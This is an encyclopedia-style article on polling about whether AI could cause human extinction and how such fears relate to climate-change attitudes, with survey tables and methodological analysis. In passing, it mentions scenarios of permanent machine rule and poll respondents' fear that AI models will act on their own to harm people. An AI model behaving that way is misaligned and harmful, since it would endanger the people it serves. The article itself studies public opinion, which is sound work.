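# Public belief that AI could cause human extinction, and its relation to attitudes toward climate change

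## Extinction, climate risk and how surveys ask about them

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Many people say it could, and many others dismiss the idea. Some observers suspect that the people who dismiss the risk from AI are the same people who dismiss the risk from climate change.

The argument over whether AI could cause human extinction reached a wide audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off an online panic. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the panic began when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

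Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likened denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, and asserted that people who already doubt one field of science, such as evolution, are more likely to doubt AI risk too. He cited a single web article for this, and no survey. People who doubt both risks are easy to find. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), the British peer Toby Young argued that the prophets of AI doom had appeared just as "the bottom has fallen out of the market for climate alarmism", and attributed both alarms to the appetites of an educated elite. The rival magazine The New World replied with *AI isn't a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young*, which mocked him for finding AI nothing to worry about, "just like climate change".

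Opposite cases are just as easy to find. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that people who accept climate science, including himself and his readers, have made a habit of denying AI's power and dangers: "The deniers are us." A columnist and an essayist cannot show what the public thinks. That requires surveys, and their results depend heavily on what the pollster means by extinction, climate change and dismissal.

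### Existential risk and dismissal

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such a collapse could happen even if people survived, for instance under permanent rule by machines. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, separates existential risks from the wider class of global catastrophic risks, which threaten serious harm to human well-being across the world. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would meet the threshold for a global catastrophe used by one foundation he cites, but humanity could still recover from it.

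In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early. If a poll question about extinction gives no date, one respondent may answer yes with the next decade in mind and another with the next million years. Most polls also ask only about extinction or "the end of humanity", which leaves out permanent collapses that humanity would survive.

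Dismissing a risk means rejecting it as unreal or not worth attention. Somebody who has thought about AI and puts the chance of extinction at 1% has not dismissed the risk, and could consistently want governments to spend heavily on reducing it. Yampolskiy similarly reserves "denial" for people who reject all concern about AI, even about systems already in use. He accepts "scepticism" as a fair name for doubts about superintelligent systems, since they do not exist yet and cannot be tested.

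In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that people who call AI's critics "denialists" are trying to brush them off as frightened, under-informed or wishful. Survey researchers need to respect her point that a person can reject talk of extinction and still campaign against the harms AI does now. "Dismissal" is best used only to describe someone's attitude to one named risk, without judging whether the attitude is mistaken.

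### Three claims about climate change

People who argue about "believing in" climate change usually fail to distinguish three claims: that it is real and human-caused, that it is serious, and that it could cause human extinction. Each claim is stronger than the one before, so a person can accept the first two without accepting the third.

People can expect climate change to do great harm without expecting it to cause human extinction. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind*, a September 2026 column in The Spectator Australia, is an example. The columnist is sure that climate change is real and expects it to cost trillions, drown river deltas and kill an extra quarter of a million people a year, a figure he takes from the World Health Organization. But he insists that "it will not be the end of us", and he fears AI far more. A pollster who asked him only about extinction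 would wrongly count him as a climate sceptic.

His doubt about extinction has support in the research. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". Climate scientists have also criticized overstatement. An article on RealClimate, a climate science site, describes how the protest group Extinction Rebellion moved from the well-established loss of plant and animal species to forecasts of billions of human deaths that lack solid support.

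Climate dismissal means denying that climate change is happening, that humans cause it, or that it is serious. Doubting only that it will cause extinction does not count. Bregman lists the positions that climate deniers have retreated through over the years: the planet is not warming; it is warming, but not because of us; we are causing it, but it won't be that bad; it is bad, but it is China's fault and too expensive to fix. People who hold the last position accept the risk but dispute what to do about it.

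Pollsters often ask whether climate change is real and serious, but ask whether AI could cause human extinction. Comparing the answers can be misleading, since a respondent can reject the AI claim simply because it is much stronger. It is fairer to compare how many people think each could cause extinction, or how worried they are about each.

### How pollsters put the question

Pollsters use concern questions to ask how worried people are about an outcome. Worry depends on how likely, how bad and how close the outcome seems, and a respondent can be very worried about every item in the survey.

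In a likelihood question, respondents give a probability in words or as a number. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk at Harvard on the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They offered seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The lowest was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so respondents who thought the outcome impossible chose the same range as those who put it at 3%, and the researchers counted both as 2.5% when computing averages. They also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which they acknowledge may have raised the estimates.

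Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a survey of AI researchers that let people write in any number. That format can distinguish 0% from 3%, but some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. A few high answers also raise the mean (the ordinary average) while barely moving the median (the middle answer). If nine people write 1% and one writes 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

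In a list question, pollsters show respondents several possible causes of extinction, such as nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI, and ask which are most likely. If respondents may pick only one, nobody can pick both AI and climate change, so the two will look like competing concerns even in a country where everyone fears both.

Open-ended questions let respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into themes. Pollsters use these questions to find out how much an issue matters to people who haven't been prompted about it, and why people answered another question as they did.

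### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that has shaped much of this polling: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

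The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* does not mention climate change, but its signatories include Bill McKibben, one of the best-known American climate campaigners, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum discussion of the release, one commenter thought the omission was tactically correct because many people would refuse to treat AI as comparable to climate change. Another expected both American parties to criticize a comparison, with the left seeing it as a sign of not caring enough about the climate and the right as proof that AI risk was as fake as climate change.

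Pollsters soon began asking the public whether they agreed with the sentence. It is a convenient survey item, but it combines several claims: that AI poses some risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that it belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. A respondent who doubts any one of these claims may disagree with the whole sentence.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, then coded the explanations of those who disagreed. Some said AI could not cause extinction. Others wrote that the danger was distant, that humans would stay in control, or that other problems were more pressing. A count of disagreement alone would not distinguish people who dismiss the risk from those who think AI is dangerous but rank it below nuclear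 war.

### Samples and margins of error

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of postal addresses. For an opt-in sample, the pollster picks from volunteers who have signed up to an online panel, often for small payments, and gives extra weight to underrepresented groups. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older people or people without degrees, but not for a difference that nobody measured. For example, people who answer online surveys for money may well use AI more than other people do. The audience that Kestin and Soares polled is a more extreme case, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researchers warn of this self-selection.

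The margin of error describes how far a survey result might differ by chance from the true figure for the population. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 300 it is nearly 6 points, so claims about small groups need more caution than results for the full sample. The formula assumes random sampling, so it is only an approximation for opt-in polls. It also doesn't account for question wording, and switching from a concern question to a list question can change a result by far more than 3 points.

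### What it means for one attitude to predict another

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about both risks and gets the following answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Dismiss AI risk | Do not dismiss AI risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dismiss climate change | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Do not dismiss climate change | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

In the table, 150 of the 300 people who dismiss climate change (50%) also dismiss AI risk, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the two attitudes were unrelated, only about 108 of the 300 would dismiss AI risk, since 36% of the whole sample does. In a random sample of this size, a 20-point gap is much too large to attribute to chance.

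Correlation summarizes the pattern as one number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For this table it is (150 × 490 − 150 × 210) / √(300 × 700 × 360 × 640), or about 0.19. Statisticians would say that climate dismissal "predicts" AI dismissal here, but they would not mean that one causes the other, since some other trait might produce both attitudes.

A correlation of 0.19 is nearly useless for predicting any one person's view. Someone guessing whether each of the 1,000 respondents dismisses AI risk, knowing nothing else about them, would do best to guess "does not dismiss it" every time, and would be right 640 times. Knowing each respondent's view of climate change would not improve that score. The 300 climate dismissers are evenly split on AI risk, so either guess would be right for 150 of them, and "does not dismiss it" remains the best guess for the other 700. Most of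 the people who dismiss AI risk (210 of 360) do not dismiss climate change.

### Individuals and societies

The table is relevant to the claim that a person who dismisses one risk is more likely to dismiss the other. Writers often move from this claim about individuals to the claim that a society that neglects one great risk will neglect the next. Futurism reported that the physicist Max Tegmark made the societal claim by comparing the response to superintelligent AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which much of humanity ignores an approaching comet that stands for climate change. Mark Beeson, in the online journal *Independent Australia*, likewise discussed leaders who mishandle climate action alongside the unchecked rise of superintelligent AI.

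Either claim could be true without the other. If half the people in a country dismissed only climate change and the other half dismissed only AI risk, the correlation between the two attitudes would be −1, the opposite of what the claim about individuals implies. The country might still fail to act on either risk because each half blocked the other. Opinion polls can test the claim about individuals, but testing the claim about societies means looking at laws, budgets and institutions. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) disagrees with Tegmark that the response to AI repeats the response to climate change. He argues that governments have built a large if inadequate response to climate change, with a standing scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars, but almost nothing comparable for AI.

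There are four competing explanations of how a person's attitudes toward AI risk and climate change are related. The first is that a single disposition, such as distrust of experts or of alarm in general, underlies both attitudes. The second is that the two worries compete, so a person preoccupied with climate change worries less about AI. The third is that political identity determines each attitude, because people adopt their political side's view of a risk. The fourth is that people judge each risk on its own evidence, in which case doubt about AI risk need not be related to doubt about climate change.

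## How many people think AI could end humanity

In American polls from 2026, the share of people who take the risk from AI seriously ranges from 27% to 73%. Much of the gap comes from pollsters asking different questions, though opinion may also have shifted during the year.

### From 2023 to the spring of 2026

In April 2023 YouGov, which polls people from its own opt-in panel, asked American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. The question came right after one about pausing AI development, which mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" and may have made people more anxious. After criticism in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens with a modified design and got about the same result.

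YouGov has since repeated the question several times. MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the results from late 2024, and YouGov published those from March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Survey dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---:|
| April 2023 | US adults | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
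| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% |

Concern rose by nine points between the end of 2024 and April 2026. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it only brought concern back to its 2023 level, which may have been an early peak, since an open letter calling for a pause in AI development was in the news at the time.

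Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, found a similar dip and recovery in the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good, which was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Since two pollsters found the same pattern with different questions, the dip was probably real. On this evidence, public fear of AI did not grow steadily between 2023 and the spring of 2026.

The 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 poll consisted of 18% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. Another 22% were not very concerned, 16% were not concerned at all, and 18% were not sure. YouGov also asked about fifteen other possible effects of AI, showing each person a random ten. More people were very concerned about each of these than about the end of the human race, from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for misleading fake video and audio. Many Americans who worry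 about AI therefore worry mainly about something other than extinction.

In the same poll, 54% thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, but only 45% were concerned that it would end the human race. So at least 9% of the sample believed this about AI's intelligence without being concerned about extinction.

In the late 2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be concerned about extinction (49%) than adults overall (36%). But respondents rated their own knowledge, and those who follow alarming news about AI may count that as knowing a great deal.

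Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. It found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned and 45% were not. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Since AI is a technology, anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should logically share this broader concern, so the broader concern should be at least as common. But it was four percentage points less common than concern about AI in the question asked a month later. The difference could be chance, or naming AI may have brought to mind a danger that the word "technology" did not.

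The results of likelihood questions were further apart. In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov polled 1,770 American adults, and 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026 The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. This fear is unlikely to have halved in about seven months, because concern in YouGov's polls did not fall between June 2025 and April 2026. Polling registered voters instead of all adults may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably matters more. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "extinction", and some people would use it for a collapse of civilization that left many survivors.

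### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several people inside the AI industry publicly warned about extinction. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post set off the online panic, left Anthropic warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, covered both warnings and reported that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. His extinction estimate covers systems that companies have yet to build.

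According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), AI company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk. The public was thus hearing about extinction from people with inside knowledge and, in some cases, a commercial interest in making AI seem powerful.

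The news site Politico commissioned the London firm Public First to poll 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Together, these groups made up 63% of the sample, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

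Politico also asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of the sample thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. A person who sees the warnings as marketing can reject them without having any view on how AI might cause extinction.

Concern was even greater in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of the month. It found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all.

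People who worry that AI threatens human survival may be thinking of humans misusing it rather than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing so. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could agree that AI threatens human survival and still consider a machine takeover fantasy. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

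Support for slowing AI down was also high in these polls, though the questions were not comparable. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing development to reduce the risks and 31% favoured continuing for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options; 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC held this view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

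These answers are weak evidence about belief in extinction, because people can want slower development to protect jobs or privacy. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Some people who weren't concerned about survival must therefore have supported the standards.

### Whether the warnings changed opinion

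YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September come from questions too different to show whether the warnings frightened more people. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival. A person can think that AI might threaten humanity and still expect humanity to survive.

The pollsters also recorded uncertainty differently. YouGov counted 18% as not sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no rating of their concern. Excluding people without an opinion raises the concerned share to 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, and narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the September warnings, but the two polls cannot show how much.

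The Quinnipiac University Poll allows a fair comparison because it asked the same question about AI in daily life before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from the end of March. The warnings did not noticeably alter these expectations, but someone could become more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

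The evidence of a change is better on extinction itself, although it covers a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. Overall concern was still at 45% in early April 2026, so much of the rise among liberals probably came later in the year, unless other groups had grown less worried in the meantime. These figures don't show whether the rise came before or after Coxon resigned.

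YouGov reported rising concern about AI in both the United States and Britain. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Both headlines refer to AI in general rather than extinction. Worry about AI probably did grow in 2026, but there is much less evidence for any particular estimate of how much fear of extinction grew, or how long the increase will last.

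### How the question changes the answer

Here are the American results side by side. Politico's poll appears three times because its total depends on how strong an answer must be to count.

| Poll | What the counted respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
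| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

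Depending on which answers a writer counts, Politico's figures from 2,064 people could support a headline that most Americans see a risk of AI destroying humanity, or that about one in six thinks it almost certain. The 63% is especially hard to interpret because people may understand "moderate" differently. One person may call a 1% chance of human extinction moderate, or even severe, because the outcome is so bad, while another may use "moderate" only for a chance near 50%.

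Questions about concern are ambiguous in a different way, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could answer either "very concerned" or "not very concerned" without contradicting themselves.

Conditions in a question also affect the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects governments to impose good safeguards could agree and still be optimistic. "Significant harm" also covers disasters far smaller than extinction, so agreeing is much weaker than believing that AI will end humanity.

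In Britain, YouGov has obtained very different figures depending on the question. In one survey of 1,287 UK adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and only 20% said they were not. But when YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 17% picked AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and well behind nuclear war. The surveys were taken at different times, but a change in opinion is unlikely to explain most of the 58-point gap. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can say they are concerned about it, but would pick it from the list only if they also thought it more likely than most of the other threats to cause extinction.

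YouGov (2025) used the same format in the United States in August 2025, asking 1,128 adult citizens which threats were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and letting them select up to three. Anyone who seriously feared four of the threats had to leave one out, so the results are a poor guide to how many people think any given threat could cause extinction.

The period a question covers also affects the answers. In the British polling of 2022 and 2023, only 9% to 11% thought that a human extinction event of any kind was likely in their lifetime. Many people who accept that AI could "eventually" threaten humanity are probably thinking of a later century. When Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, partly to check YouGov's early results, it asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50, so people could say that they saw the danger as real but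 distant. Hubinger's warning was about the next decade, so we can't tell from polls with no time limit how many people share his view.

A poll can also ask whether extinction is realistic, rather than how concerned people are or how likely they think it is. On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked British respondents to choose whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question does more than one about concern to separate people who dismiss the risk from people who take it seriously. But "realistic" has no fixed probability. A person who puts the chance at 2% might call it realistic, as a homeowner might call a fire realistic, or unrealistic because it will probably not happen.

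### Asking for a number

Surveys that ask for a percentage, rather than offering words such as "moderate" and "likely", can still be summarized in very different ways. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The two figures differ because many people gave the same very low number, while the rest gave a wide range of higher ones. A journalist could accurately report that Americans most often put the risk at about 1%, or that half of them put it at about 15% or more.

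A median of 15% helps explain why the polls seem to disagree. A woman who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 15% could, without changing her mind, tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. If YouGov gave her a list of threats, she might leave AI out because she thought three others were more likely.

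But most people probably do not hold a belief as exact as 15%. Few have ever had to estimate the probability of human extinction, and many probably pick a number on the spot that feels suitably low or high. The answer format can influence which number they pick. On a percentage scale, most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and writing 1% instead would overstate their belief by a factor of 10,000.

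The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, attached a public survey to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Using a different response format reportedly cut the public's median estimates by orders of magnitude. A cut of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, would reduce an estimate of 15% to 0.15%.

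An effect of that size does not prove that the lower numbers are people's true beliefs. A format that makes it easy to answer "1 in a million" may also make that answer seem sensible, just as a percentage scale may make 5% seem low. A more cautious conclusion is that many people have a rough sense that the risk is small, or worrying, but no stable number in mind. Researchers can still use numerical answers to compare groups who answered in the same format, but they should not treat the public's median as a forecast or compare it with an expert's estimate obtained in a different way.

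### What holds across different wordings

A substantial minority of Americans take the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. In 2026, 17% told Politico's pollster that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 18% told YouGov that they were very concerned about it ending the human race, and 27% of voters polled by The Argument thought extinction likely. These answers are strong enough that vague unease about technology probably doesn't explain all of them. But some people exaggerate in surveys or click without reading, so the smallest shares are less reliable than their margins of error imply.

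Polls do not establish that most Americans think AI *will* end humanity. The 53% in the Yahoo and YouGov poll supports that claim, but the 27% in The Argument's poll contradicts it. Majorities in the September polls endorsed weaker claims, that AI poses at least a moderate risk or could threaten human survival. Expressing concern in a poll also doesn't show how much the issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, and few voters name AI as a top political issue.

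People who show no concern at all are a minority. The closest answer to dismissal in most of these polls is "not at all concerned", which 16% of Americans chose in YouGov's spring poll and 11% chose in Quinnipiac's September poll. This measure is imperfect because a fatalist who expects extinction but sees no point in worrying might choose that answer, while someone who dismisses the risk might choose "not very concerned". Even if everyone who chose either answer dismissed the risk, they would make up 38% of YouGov's sample and 25% of Quinnipiac's.

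Because few people are wholly unconcerned about AI ending humanity, it is harder to find out whether they also dismiss climate change. In YouGov's spring poll, they made up 16% of the sample, or about 176 people. If YouGov had asked them about climate change and half had dismissed it, the margin of error would have been more than seven points either way, even before allowing for weighting.

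## AI and climate change in the same surveys

In nearly every survey since 2023 that asked the same people about both risks, respondents took climate change more seriously than AI. The gap ranged from six to nearly fifty percentage points, largely because pollsters asked about the risks in such different ways. The results rarely show whether people who worry about one risk also worry about the other, since a pollster can publish a total for each without publishing how the answers overlap.

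### Picking causes from a list

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these results for the six causes Americans chose most often in August 2025, when they could pick up to three from a list.

| Cause | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% | 26% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 20% | 31% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 13% | 24% |
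| Robots or AI | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 13% | 19% |

About twice as many people picked climate change as picked AI. Adults under 30 were nearly twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to pick each of them. Both age groups averaged a little over two picks per person, so the difference does not come from younger adults picking more options overall. Younger adults picked pandemics and asteroids less often than older adults did.

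The age groups are small, with 293 people under 30 and 216 aged 65 and over. After allowing for weighting, the ten-point gap on AI is only slightly larger than chance could produce, while the 23-point gap on climate change is much too large to be due to chance. The age group more likely to pick AI is also more likely to pick climate change. By contrast, Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change but slightly less likely to pick AI.

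YouGov repeated the question six weeks later in a survey of 1,101 people that was mostly about religion. According to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 51% picked nuclear war, 35% climate change and 12% AI. The four-point fall for AI is about as large as chance can produce between two samples of this size.

Asking people to pick likely causes of extinction from a list can greatly understate how many believe in a given threat. In that survey, 46% of the sample said that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation will happen, but only 14% picked "a religious apocalypse" as a likely cause of extinction. Some believers may not count the Last Judgment as extinction, and others may have chosen three worldly dangers instead.

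British results from early 2022 also show that people can leave a threat off the list without dismissing it. YouGov found that only 16% of Britons thought the bees dying out was among the most likely causes of human extinction, yet 72% wanted the government to prepare for it. For climate change, 81% wanted contingency plans, about twice the share who picked it from the list. So we can't assume that all of the 84% of Americans who left out AI in August 2025 dismissed it.

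### Naming causes without a list

Fewer people name AI when they have to come up with causes of human extinction themselves. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked the results by hand. They estimated that 58% of the British public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI.

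Climate change came first partly because the researchers counted nuclear weapons and war in general as separate categories. When they combined the two, 75% of people mentioned one or the other, compared with 65% who mentioned climate change or other environmental problems.

In the open-ended survey, 58% of people named climate change and 9% named AI, compared with 38% and 17% in YouGov's 2023 British survey, which gave respondents a list. AI's share was lower even though most people in the open-ended survey filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average. Giving more answers would raise the share for almost any cause people could easily think of. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. An earlier open-ended survey by the Existential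 Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, found similarly low shares for AI, at about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents.

A list of answers probably understates how readily people think of the risk from climate change, and it may overstate how readily they think of the risk from AI, because it suggests an answer that many would not have given on their own. By 2024, British people were much more used to thinking of climate change than of AI as something that could end humanity, but that does not mean they had considered AI and rejected it.

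### Why limited picks cannot show whether the concerns go together

Because a pick for climate change leaves fewer for AI, a limit on picks pushes the correlation between the two below zero even if the concerns are unrelated. In a simple case, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose everyone picks exactly three of twelve causes at random. Let σ² be the variance of the picks for one cause (how much they differ between people) and ρ the correlation between any two causes. Everybody's picks add up to three, so the total has no variance:

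12σ² + (12 × 11)ρσ² = 0

Solving this gives ρ = −1/11, or about −0.09. A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that fear of climate change displaces fear of AI, even though people had chosen at random.

In real surveys, people can leave picks unused. Someone who picks three causes is more likely to include both AI and climate change than someone who picks one, which raises the correlation between the two. People with unused picks can also add a new fear without dropping an old one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, YouGov found that the share of Britons picking nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the share picking climate change had barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

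Elsey and Moss tried to remove the distortion from their own data. In one of their two methods, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times without changing how often each cause was mentioned or how many answers each person gave. They checked whether any pair of causes appeared together more or less often in the real data than in the shuffled versions. They found no link between AI and climate change robust enough to highlight. However, only about 130 people in a sample of that size would have named AI, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

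The strongest associations were negative, including one between climate change and pollution. Respondents who had written "climate change" probably felt that they had already covered the environment, rather than caring less about pollution. A negative association can therefore arise because people treat two answers as the same worry, even after a correction for the limited number of picks.

Limiting how many risks people can pick can also distort comparisons between groups. In the same survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. The researchers suggest this may simply be because these voters named climate change less often, which left them a pick for another risk. They recommend asking people to rate every risk separately.

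### Rating each threat separately

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of the end of the human race. Respondents could express concern about all nine. 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about a world war. The figures were 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI and 42% for an act of God. The lowest was 25%, for an alien invasion.

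The gap between climate change and AI was six points, compared with 18 in the 2025 American list question. The question format is a better explanation for this difference than a change in opinion, though opinion may have changed between the surveys.

Early in the poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI and far fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons. So at least 23% of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but had not expressed concern when asked about the end of humanity in general.

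YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be likelier than a broader event that includes it. Extinction by nuclear war is one way for humanity to go extinct, so it cannot be more probable than extinction overall. But people often judge a specific story to be likelier because it is easier to picture. The label fits loosely, because YouGov asked about concern rather than probability. Some respondents may also have answered the general question without thinking of nuclear war, then become concerned when YouGov mentioned it.

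Naming a cause seems to raise concern about it, so the 46% for AI and the 52% for climate change may both overstate how many people worry about extinction from these causes without being prompted. Comparing the two figures is more reliable, since YouGov named both causes.

In the same poll, such worries seemed to go together. Of the respondents, 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 17% were not that concerned about any. If the nine concerns had been unrelated, multiplying the shares for each cause gives expected figures of less than 0.1% and about 0.3%.

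So people who fear extinction from one threat tend to fear it from others too. Part of this pattern is trivial, because anyone who fears a nuclear war also fears a world war, and some people choose the same answer all the way down a page. The pattern also may not apply equally to every pair of threats. At least 17% of the sample were concerned about neither AI nor climate change, compared with about 26% expected if the two concerns were unrelated. Because 17% is only a minimum, the figures for all nine threats don't show whether the two concerns occur together more or less often than chance would predict.

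### The young worry more about both

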